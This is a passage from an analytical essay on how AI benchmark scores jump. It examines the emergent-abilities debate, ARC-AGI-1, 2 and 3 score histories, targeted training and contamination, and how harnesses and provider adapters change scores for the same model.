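Together, these rules can turn a moderate improvement into a very large jump in score. Suppose a model finishes the first three levels of every game using twice as many actions as a human. It scores 6/15 of 25%, which is 10%. If its successor finishes all five levels using 1.25 times as many actions as a human, it scores 64%.

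The rules also compress differences among low scores. A model that finished only the first level of each game, at four times the human count, would score 0.4%. The four models that the foundation tested at launch scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, so it was hard to tell from their scores how close any of them was to playing well. Ho and colleagues describe the same problem with new benchmarks in general. When nearly every model is still on the flat part of the curve, nobody can tell where the steep part begins, and the estimated difficulty is probably too high.

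To save money, the foundation also stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible, since a model that slow would earn at most about 4% for that level. But players must complete the levels in order, so a model stopped on the second level also loses its chance at the last three, which carry 12/15 of the weight. A small gain in efficiency that brings a model under the limit could therefore let it reach the levels that make up most of a game's score.

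### The dispute over emergent abilities

The idea that scoring can create jumps became prominent in a debate about model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored at or near chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it, so nobody could predict it by extending the trend from the smaller models.

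Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They proposed that the probability of getting each token right rises smoothly with model size, and that researchers create the jump by choosing a measure such as exact match, which requires every token of the answer to be correct. To test this, they gave models from the GPT-3 family two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. Under exact match, the larger models seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, which counts how many tokens must change to correct the answer, performance improved gradually. They also gave the smaller models many more questions and found that their accuracy, which a short test had measured as zero, was low but above chance.

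They then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks that supplied many of the original examples. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two measures, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only when the right option has the highest probability. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough measure.

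Wei objected that exact match is often the measure people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 has no use for 37. Partial credit can also reward something other than the ability being tested, because a model may get most of the digits of a long sum right without having learned to carry. The share of correct digits can therefore rise smoothly even if the model learns addition late and fairly suddenly.

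Some sharp changes also remain under a smoother measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compares models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict text, instead of by their size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below about 2.2. The threshold remained when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which gives credit for the probability a model assigns to the right answer. Past the threshold, performance improved gradually, so the result supports the claim that some abilities have a starting point better than the claim that they arrive all at once.

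*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a more abrupt change. Early in training, transformers with at least two layers develop attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Over the same short period, the models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and the loss curve has a visible bump. The loss is an average of continuous quantities, so the bump does not come from a pass mark.

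Schaeffer and colleagues are right about many of the 2022 examples, and rescoring the same outputs with partial credit, as they did, is still the first thing to try on a new jump. But these studies compared models of one family at different sizes, or one model at different points in training, whereas successive commercial releases differ in many other ways.

### Whether the common scale jumped too

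If a jump comes only from the steep part of one test's curve, a scale built from many tests should rise smoothly over the same period. Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The formula did not use release dates, yet the best models' estimated capability rose roughly in a straight line over time.

Some of the smoothness comes from the method itself, because it assumes an S-shaped curve for every benchmark and infers capability from that. It also assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. For example, Claude models did better than their general capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that required interpreting images, where Gemini models did better than predicted.

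Scores on the common scale have jumped at least once. Before September 2024 the highest-scoring model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130.0. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, then scored 136.6, and o1 reached 142.7 in December. Epoch AI puts progress among earlier models at six points a year, so each of those steps equaled about a year of progress at the old pace. The 90% interval for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0, and even the lower end is three points above the previous record. Since then the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures it examined, and attributed it to reasoning models.

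Nothing comparable happened in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra made its leap on ARC-AGI-3. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, gives 165.3 for the start of September, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra scored 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That put Astra in the lead, but almost exactly on the trend. The index includes ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but not ARC-AGI-3, so the leap could not raise it directly. Adding ARC-AGI-3 would have made little difference, because the index already draws on 59 benchmarks. An index this broad is useful for checking claims of general progress, but it can easily miss a real advance in a narrow area.

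The answer also depends on which tests go into the scale. On 3 September, Artificial Analysis scored both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol at 61 on its Intelligence Index (quoted in Willison, 2026). Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported Astra at 53, six points ahead of Sol and tied with Claude Fable 5.1, which had previously led Astra by five points. Every score had fallen, which suggests a change in the index rather than in the models. The revised index still hid opposite movements on individual tests. Astra gained 19 percentage points over Sol on a test of computer work in a terminal but lost ground on a test of office tasks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also records a switch to a new statistical model on 4 November, so later values may not be comparable with those from September.

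One remedy is to estimate from the data how many abilities a set of tests measures. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), extends item response theory so that a question can draw on several abilities at once. Ai2 fitted it to the answers of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without using information about what each benchmark was for. The analysis found two abilities, which the researchers identified as general reasoning and safety. BBQ, a test of social bias that developers usually count as a safety benchmark, had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and almost none with safety. So a jump in a new model's BBQ score probably reflects better comprehension of the stories in the questions. The method correctly predicted 79% of the time whether a model would get an unseen question right, against 70% for a guess based on the model's average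 on that benchmark. All 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the results can't settle what happened in 2026.

These methods were borrowed from human testing and may not suit AI. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that an exam board typically has many candidates and few questions, while AI testers have few models and many questions. The models also tend to cluster in ability, which the standard estimation tools were not designed for. Estimates for individual questions deserve more suspicion than the broad trend, which rests on dozens of tests.

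### A collapse read as a limit

The same arithmetic can also make a model appear to hit a limit suddenly when problems get steadily harder. In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under a rule about who may be left with whom. The other two involved swapping rows of checkers and rearranging blocks. A simulator checked every move, and a solution counted only if every move was legal and it reached the goal.

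The Apple team compared reasoning models with versions of the same models that did not reason at length. The ordinary models did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. The team interpreted these results as evidence of fundamental barriers to general reasoning in current models.

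Part of the collapse follows from the scoring. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. A model that makes a mistake on one move in a thousand, whatever the size of the puzzle, would solve 88% of puzzles with seven disks (127 moves), 36% with ten (1,023 moves) and under 2% with twelve (4,095 moves). Its success rate would fall sharply as disks were added, even though its error rate per move stayed the same.

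Alex Lawsen raised two other objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that began as a joke, listed Anthropic's Claude as a co-author and contained errors that Lawsen later acknowledged. The first was that the token limit made it impossible for models to write out full solutions to the largest puzzles. At roughly ten tokens a move, a solution for 15 disks takes about 330,000 tokens, and the Apple team allowed 64,000. The limit doesn't explain the failures at ten disks, where the list of moves needs only about 10,000 tokens. Lawsen also found that models could write a short program that solved the 15-disk puzzle, which shows that they could put the method into code but not that they could carry it out themselves.

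The other objection, that some of the puzzles were impossible, is decisive for those puzzles. With a boat that holds three, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the Apple team marked the models as failing on them. But one of the models also failed with three pairs, which is solvable in 11 moves, even though it completed the 31 moves of a five-disk Tower of Hanoi. Solution length can't explain that difference. One plausible reason is familiarity, since published solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are very common.

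Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When they used only solvable versions of River Crossing, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. In the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when the researchers let them work through the moves in stages. The output limit therefore doesn't fully explain the Tower of Hanoi failures, and the original finding partly holds.

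Later that year, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) that they had solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. They gave a small language model the strategy, made several fresh calls to it for each move, and had the calls vote before accepting a move. The result shows that the collapse depended on asking one model to produce the whole sequence unaided. It is not evidence that a model could solve the puzzle alone, because the software kept track of the disks.

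### What the scoring leaves unexplained

Changing the measure can make a jump look smaller, but the improvement remains. If the models that scored 7.8% in July and 62.7% in September on ARC-AGI-3 had both finished every level at a uniform pace, the square roots of their scores would imply that the earlier one took about 3.6 times as many actions as humans and the later one about 1.3 times as many. That gain looks less dramatic, but it is still a nearly threefold improvement in two months. If the earlier model instead left many levels unfinished, the two differ less in pace and more in how many levels they completed.

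A steep curve also can't explain why models with the same general capability get very different scores. Epoch AI rated Claude Opus 5 at 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1, well within the margin of error, but Opus 5 scored almost four times as high on ARC-AGI-3. If one general ability decided the result, their scores should have been close, however steep the curve. Something more specific must separate them, such as practice on similar games or a harness that suits one model better.

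## Score histories on fixed puzzles: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-3 has existed only since March 2026, but its two predecessors have a longer record. They use fixed puzzles, with no game to explore. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours. The solver gets two attempts, and an attempt fails if even one cell is wrong. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches, shows an example in which short red lines act as mirrors and the solver has to draw light-blue diamonds symmetrically around them.

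Chollet made the original 1,000 puzzles by hand and gave each its own rule, so remembering one puzzle's rule doesn't solve the next. Three demonstrations are too few for ordinary statistical learning. The puzzles require no language or facts, only ideas that small children have, such as objects, symmetry and counting.

Anyone can download 800 of these puzzles, 400 for training and 400 for practice tests. The private set has 100 more, used to test programs that run on the organisers' machines without internet access. That rule excludes commercial models, which run on their companies' servers. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Melanie Mitchell (2024) explains that the organisers added the semi-private set of 100 puzzles so that people could test such models without sending the private puzzles to the companies.

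### From 5% to 75.7%

OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. That December, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that GPT-4 could not have achieved it with more computation.

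o3 used the extra computation to make more attempts of about the same length. It made six attempts per puzzle at the lower-compute setting and 1,024 at the higher one, and attempts averaged about 56,000 tokens at both settings. As Mitchell understood the procedure, the system then submitted its most common answer.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what this cost. The first estimate for the cheaper setting was about $20 a puzzle. ARC Prize raised it to $200 using the list price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro, and later cut it to $26 using o3-pro's price. At o3-pro's price, the expensive setting cost $4,560 a puzzle, compared with the roughly $5 ARC Prize had paid people.

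The jump looks less abrupt beside other software of the time, because the 5% is GPT-4o's score when answering directly. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, had already solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. During 2024, the best score in the offline competition rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024). ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports 18% for o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, and 43% for a system by Ryan Greenblatt that had GPT-4o write 2,048 short programs for each puzzle and checked them against the demonstrations. By the time of the o3 announcement, a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could score 81% on the private set.

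Greenblatt's result matters most for the question of limits because it shows that GPT-4o could already write correct programs for many puzzles that it failed when it answered directly. It wrote them rarely, and outside software had to pick them out. o3 was still a large advance for a language model given only a simple prompt, but the 5% score understated what the previous generation could be made to do.

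### Breakthrough or preparation

Chollet also wrote that o3's improvement "proves that architecture is everything". He was using the word to cover more than the layout of a network. He guessed that o3 searches through many possible chains of thought while a second model judges them, and he counted this search as part of the architecture. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought that o3 might be a single language model producing text in the usual way. OpenAI did not publish enough to show who was right. If Lambert was, the network may have been an ordinary transformer, with the jump coming from its training and from working for longer. The result would then be a case of headroom, which is close to the opposite of what Chollet concluded.

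o3 had also prepared for the test. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this version on 75% of the public training set, or 300 puzzles. Chollet had published those puzzles for that purpose, so this broke no rule. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without the training, and so could not say how much it helped.

Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies abstraction and analogy, was impressed by the scores but doubted that they measured what the test was meant to. The test was originally meant to be solvable with little or no training on such puzzles and without vast computation. Mitchell also asked whether o3 had learned concepts it could use elsewhere. DeepMind once trained a network to play the video game Breakout very well, but other researchers found that its play collapsed when they moved the paddle up by a few pixels. Mitchell wanted similar tests for o3, using variations on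 each puzzle and the same concepts in other settings.

Mitchell also complained that 100 puzzles are too few for strong conclusions. A score of 75.7% on a set that small has a margin of error of about eight points either way. That margin is far too small to explain a rise from 5%, but it makes small differences between models hard to interpret.

Memorised answers are also unlikely to explain the jump. A model that relied on them should have done much worse on the hidden puzzles than on the public ones, but o3, at the cheaper setting, scored 82.8% on the 400 public evaluation puzzles, only seven points more than on the hidden ones. GPT-4o had scored 9% on the public puzzles and 5% on the hidden ones.

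OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, the model often failed to return an answer. By June, ARC Prize had a usable score for that setting, 60.8% at $0.50 a puzzle, which it published in *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*. OpenAI said that it had not trained the released model directly on ARC puzzles, that it had tuned the model for chat and added vision, and that the model had less computation available than the December version.

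Because so many things changed at once, nobody can say how much of the 15-point fall came from leaving out the ARC training. But the released o3, without direct training on the puzzles and at a small fraction of the cost, still scored 12 times as high as GPT-4o. Both models had probably seen some ARC puzzles on the web. Most of the jump therefore seems to have come from something other than those 300 puzzles.

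### The climb on version 2

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format as ARC-AGI-1, but the rules have more steps, and each step depends on the result of the one before. Some puzzles give symbols a meaning that the solver has to infer, or apply a rule only in certain contexts. People take about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds on ARC-AGI-1. At least two people solved each puzzle, though the average tester solved about 60% of them.

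At launch, language models without reasoning training scored 0% and ARC Prize (2025) reported single digits for reasoning models. Scores then rose quickly.

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | o3, December 2024 version | about 4% | about $200 |
| June 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
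| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% | $3.64 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |

The organisers' human panel cost about $17 a puzzle, according to The Decoder. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had the leading score, 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

Some later jumps were as steep as o3's. By OpenAI's own figures, quoted by IntuitionLabs, GPT-5.1 scored 17.6% and its immediate successor, GPT-5.2, scored 52.9%. Other gains came from software built around a model. The startup Poetiq built a harness that has a model write code for each puzzle, runs the code, and sends errors back for correction. It raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54% without changing the weights, but the cost rose from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that Poetiq answered an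 objection that this solver was specific to ARC by saying the broader system behind it was meant for general use.

Scores in the offline competition started lower and caught up later. In 2025 the winning team, NVARC from Nvidia, scored 24.03% on the private set at about $0.20 a puzzle. Faisal reports that on 4 December 2026 the organisers announced a winning score of 91.25%, by Yi-Chia Chen, and that three other teams passed 85%. These programs run offline on the private set, so leaked answers can't explain the scores.

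Improvements in nearly every part of the software contributed to the rise. NVARC used a model with four billion parameters. A year later, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) described an entry built on an open Chinese model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit the contest's four graphics cards. Several agents write and test programs for each puzzle, and another reviews their answers. The entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It had 12 hours for the whole test, or about three minutes per puzzle if it had to attempt all 240 hidden ones. Frieder credits many complementary choices in design, inference and training, and says no single component was decisive.

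### The organisers' case for targeted training

The ARC Prize Foundation believes that practice explains part of the rise in scores on both versions, and describes how this could happen without any leak of test puzzles. A developer asks a model to invent new puzzles in the ARC style, has it solve them, checks the solutions automatically, and trains it on the reasoning that led to correct ones. The improved model then repeats the process. When a puzzle is written as a short program, checking is easy because running the program on a new grid gives the right output.

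After a model has practised on millions of such puzzles, a hidden puzzle may have a unique rule and still resemble several that the model has seen. The model would then need to adapt much less during the test, or not at all. ARC-AGI-2 may have been especially vulnerable to this. According to eWeek, its designers matched the public evaluation set statistically to the two hidden ones so that scores would be comparable. This also gave developers 120 puzzles representative of the hidden sets.

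In the offline competition, NVARC did this kind of training openly. It generated more than 100,000 artificial puzzles, and its code is public. It still scored only 24%, so training on many puzzles with a small model and a small budget was not enough for a high score. Commercial developers do not publish their training data, so the organisers had to look for signs of such training in the models' output.

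ARC Prize's software sends puzzles as arrays of digits, with no mention of ARC or colours. Yet in its reasoning, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Target is Green (3)" and referred to 6 as magenta. These are the colours conventionally used to display those numbers in ARC puzzles. Chollet and colleagues take this as strong evidence that ARC data are well represented in the underlying model.

That much seems right, but it doesn't show targeted training. The puzzles have been public since 2019, and papers, forum posts and code about them use the same colours. A model could have learned the convention from ordinary web text without solving any practice puzzles. The organisers say they can't tell whether the practice was deliberate or incidental, or measure how much it raised the scores.

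### The drop from version 1 to version 2

The move from ARC-AGI-1 to the harder ARC-AGI-2 gives some indirect evidence about why a model did well on the first version. Its score should fall steeply if it had practised that kind of puzzle, and less steeply if it had become better at reasoning in general.

Vahdati and colleagues report that scores fell by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 whatever the method, and infer a fundamental weakness in combining several steps. But the drops in their own survey vary far more than that. Jeremy Berman's program-writing system fell from 79.6% to 29.4%, which is within their range, but one competition entry fell from 60.5% to 2.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 only from 93.0% to 68.8%, and Gemini 3 Deep Think only from 96.0% to 84.6%. They also accept elsewhere in the survey that the size of the drop depends on scale.

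Some drop in scores was inevitable because longer rules give a solver more chances to make an error. Rules average 1.3 steps in version 1 and 2.7 in version 2, according to the survey. If a solver has the same probability of getting each step right, and errors are independent, a score of *s* on version 1 should become *s* raised to the power 2.7/1.3 on version 2. The table compares this rough prediction with the actual scores.

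| System | Version 1 | Version 2, predicted from length | Version 2, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high (June 2025) | 60.8% | 36% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 90.5% | 81% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 93.0% | 86% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 2026) | 96.0% | 92% | 84.6% |
| GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | 98.5% | 97% | 95.8% |

Every system did worse than length alone predicts, and o3 did much worse. Practice on version 1 would explain the shortfall, but so would harder individual steps, which the designers set out to create. The December version of o3, which had trained on 300 ARC puzzles, fell even further, from 75.7% to about 4%. The difference between that and the other version's 6.5% is only about three puzzles out of 120, too few to show that the training was responsible.

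The shortfall then shrank to almost nothing. We would expect this recovery if developers had trained their models specifically for version 2, whose public puzzles they had been able to study since March 2025. But the public puzzles did not help every model. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from July 2026, scored 53.5% on version 1 and only 10.3% on version 2. In October 2026, Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 74.0% and 23.5%. These drops look much like those of 2025, although the puzzles had been public for well over a year.

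Comparing models with similar scores on version 1 also suggests that time spent with the new puzzles had only a modest effect. GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 90.5% on version 1, scored 54.2% on version 2 in December 2025. Five models from the summer and autumn of 2026 scored within a point of it on version 1 and between 59.6% and 65.8% on version 2. On this evidence, most of the recovery came from models that had also improved on version 1.

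A joint rise in version 1 and version 2 scores is not strong evidence against targeted training. The formats are identical and the older puzzles are easier, so millions of practice puzzles in the newer style would probably raise both scores. Better general reasoning would also raise both. The two scores are not very tightly related, though. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and xAI's Grok 4.6 both scored 87.5% on version 1 in August 2026, but 42.4% and 67.1%, respectively, on version 2. Grok 4.6 may have had more practice, or it may cope better with long rules.

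The weaker models' scores are equally ambiguous. The developers may have skipped the practice, or the models may have been too small to benefit from it. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing what each developer trained on, or using hidden puzzles that practice on the public ones could not cover. ARC Prize Foundation chose the second approach and concluded that future hidden sets must be out-of-distribution, meaning deliberately different in kind from any public examples.

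## One model, different software: the ARC-AGI-3 scores

The ARC Prize Foundation applied that conclusion when it designed ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark has 25 public games, which show the format, and two hidden sets of 55 games each, one semi-private and one private. The foundation deliberately left many of the hidden games' mechanics out of the public ones, so practising on imitations of the public games should help less than it did with ARC-AGI-2.

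Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has up to five action keys and an undo key, and can click on a cell, though some games allow only a few of these. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine rules the player has already met. The designers ruled out letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge of the world would not help. They ran programs that pressed keys at random for up to a million moves, to check that a player could not get past the tutorial by luck. The foundation then kept only games that at least two of the ten human testers finished.

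According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people and models received the same information, and neither was told that this was an ARC test. In March, the prompt told models only that they were playing a game, that the goal was to win, and how to reply.

The foundation also wanted its official leaderboard to discount, as far as possible, gains from targeting the test. The leaderboard never includes scores on the public games, because a developer could tune a system to them. The foundation also objects to preparing for this type of game in general, either by training on similar games or by building strategies into a harness.

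The second kind of preparation is hard to police. ARC Prize's testing policy bars companies from retaining the test data. For commercial models, it accepts only companies with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, on the theory that paying customers push them towards general ability. ARC Prize also compares public and semi-private scores for signs of leakage. None of these measures would reveal that a company had trained a model on thousands of games it designed itself.

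### From 0.5% to 100%

The table gives the best verified scores on the semi-private games. The standard harness keeps only the model's visible replies, while the provider adapter also keeps its hidden reasoning and summarises long sessions.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
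| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 100.0% |

The November adapter scores come from ARC Prize's results list, which doesn't show which harness produced each figure. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the adapter for its 100%. Fable 5.2's 97.7% must also come from the adapter, since its standard score is 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.1% on the same list, so three companies had nearly perfect scores within eight months of the launch.

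Other developers were far behind on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had scored about the same on ARC-AGI-2 (83.9%) but 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3. Skill at ARC-AGI-2's fixed puzzles evidently doesn't guarantee skill at ARC-AGI-3's games, although part of the 70-point difference on ARC-AGI-3 could come from the harness.

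### Changes to the test itself

Shortly after launch, on 14 April, ARC Prize changed the human baseline on each level from the second-best player to the median player and released new versions of 15 games, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). An easier baseline raises scores, but it can't have raised them much for models that were below 1%, and it was in place well before July.

The standard harness changed less visibly. In March the organisers told the model in its prompt that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn. In the version from 21 September, which Lencevicius (2026) used in *When the harness decides success*, they explicitly invited the model to include any context it wanted to carry forward. In both July and September the harness dropped the oldest turns once the record passed 175,000 characters. So the mechanism stayed the same, but at some point the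 organisers began to ask for notes more directly. At Astra's launch, ARC Prize described the harness as letting a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, which suggests that Astra had the newer wording.

A sentence like that can affect a model's score. Lencevicius gave a small OpenAI model a simple task that required it to use a fact from an earlier turn after the harness had dropped that turn. The model had ten options, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The model chose correctly 7.5% of the time without the invitation to take notes and 28.5% of the time with it.

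The July runs were also disputed. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* says the dispute was about whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, the interface may explain some of Opus 5's fourfold lead over Sol, which is surprising given the two models' similar general capability. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* calls Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% a like-for-like comparison. That is much closer to like-for-like than comparing 7.8% with 99.9%, but nobody has published a new run of Sol with September's wording.

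### The same weights in different software

The cleanest way to measure the effect of a harness is to hold the model fixed. OpenAI, NVIDIA (2026), Lencevicius, ARC Prize itself and researchers at Duke University all made such comparisons.

| Model | New software | Before | After | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Duke harness | 0.0% | 97.1% | one public game |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Duke harness | 0.0% | 0.0% | another public game |
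| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's two settings | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25 public games |
| Claude Opus 5 | NVIDIA's AVO | 30% | 100% | before: semi-private; after: 25 public |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | provider adapter | 9.2% | 71.8% | four public games |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | provider adapter | 62.7% | 98.6% | 55 semi-private games |

Only the Astra comparison uses hidden games throughout. NVIDIA's appears to compare a score on the public games with the official score on the semi-private ones, so both the software and the games differ. The organisers have also given conflicting accounts of which games are easier. In April they said the hidden games were significantly harder than the public ones, but in their current policy they say the public games are harder than the semi-private set. Sol's official scores, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the April description better.

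The Duke harness let the model run Python code to search its record of the game. Its developers worked with only three public games, and the foundation then tried the harness on the rest. Opus 4.6's score rose from zero to nearly full marks on a variant of one game and stayed at zero on another. The foundation concluded that the model could read the grids, and that a hand-built harness doesn't carry over reliably to unfamiliar games.

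Later harnesses did much better across the public set. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where teams report their own results, has entries at 63.1% from May and 78.4% from 1 July, both before the official record reached 7.8%. Zeng and colleagues then reported about 99%. NVIDIA's AVO, first built to speed up software for the company's graphics chips, completed all 183 levels. It took 12% fewer actions than *VISTA* (2026), a harness that lets the model work from images of the board. An agent from Strands Agents scored 99.95% by keeping the history in an outside log and retrieving only what it needed. In the research behind that design, it used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than two specialised harnesses, WorldModeler and Schema, with similar scores.

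By late summer, existing models could play the public games almost perfectly with enough help, which makes Astra's jump in September look less abrupt. But the teams could study the public games as they built their software, so we can't tell from their scores how the same systems would have done on hidden games.

The offline competition gives better evidence on that point because it uses the private set. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. Frieder's entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, ran a compressed open model that kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Its weights were not trained on the test games. The foundation's spring warning about harnesses that fail to generalise therefore no longer applies to all harnesses. However, these entrants knew what type of game to expect, and some trained their models for it.

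### What the adapter restores

One of OpenAI's two settings preserves the model's private reasoning, and the other summarises old turns instead of dropping them. OpenAI reported only their combined effect. Together, the settings also cut the number of tokens Sol produced to about a sixth.

Lencevicius tried to separate the effects of summarising old turns and preserving hidden reasoning, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games. With the standard harness, the model averaged 9%. Summarising old turns instead of dropping them raised this to 63%, without preserving hidden reasoning. Removing the invitation to write notes lowered the score to 36%, and adding preserved reasoning brought it to 72%. On these figures, most of the benefit came from retaining information from early in the game.

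The estimates are very rough because Lencevicius counted one run for each game and configuration, and two runs of the standard harness on the same game scored 58% and 18%. The adapter was also already known to help on all four games. Still, the direction of the estimates makes sense. In the simple memory task, dropping old turns did no harm when the model could look the fact up again. But a rule the model worked out by experimenting on the first level isn't written anywhere, so if the model forgets it, it has to experiment again, which uses up actions and lowers the score.

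Astra's scores at different effort settings show how much depends on this. ARC Prize ran six settings, of which the table shows four.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, reasoning effort made little difference to Astra's score. Even with reasoning off, Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness. In the standard harness, it scored twice as high with reasoning off as at low effort. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model on low effort does its thinking in hidden reasoning, which the harness discards. ARC Prize doesn't offer an explanation, and the scores may not be reliable because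 each setting was run only once.

The adapter runs were also cheaper. At maximum effort, the adapter run cost $17,332, a third less than the standard run, so the extra points didn't come from spending more on computation at test time.

### Splitting the jump

ARC Prize has published semi-private scores for three of the four combinations of model and harness. The score for the fourth, Sol with the adapter, is an estimate, and nobody has published a run to support it. On the day Astra launched, a Hacker News commenter, intenex, quoted OpenAI's announcement as putting Sol "in the ballpark of ~30%" with the new harness. OpenAI edited the announcement several times, and the estimate doesn't appear in every version.

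The figure is at least plausible. On the public games, the two settings multiplied Sol's score by 2.9, a gain of 25 points. Starting from 7.8%, the same multiple would give 22%, and the same gain in points would give 33%.

| | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Gain from the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) | about 22 points |
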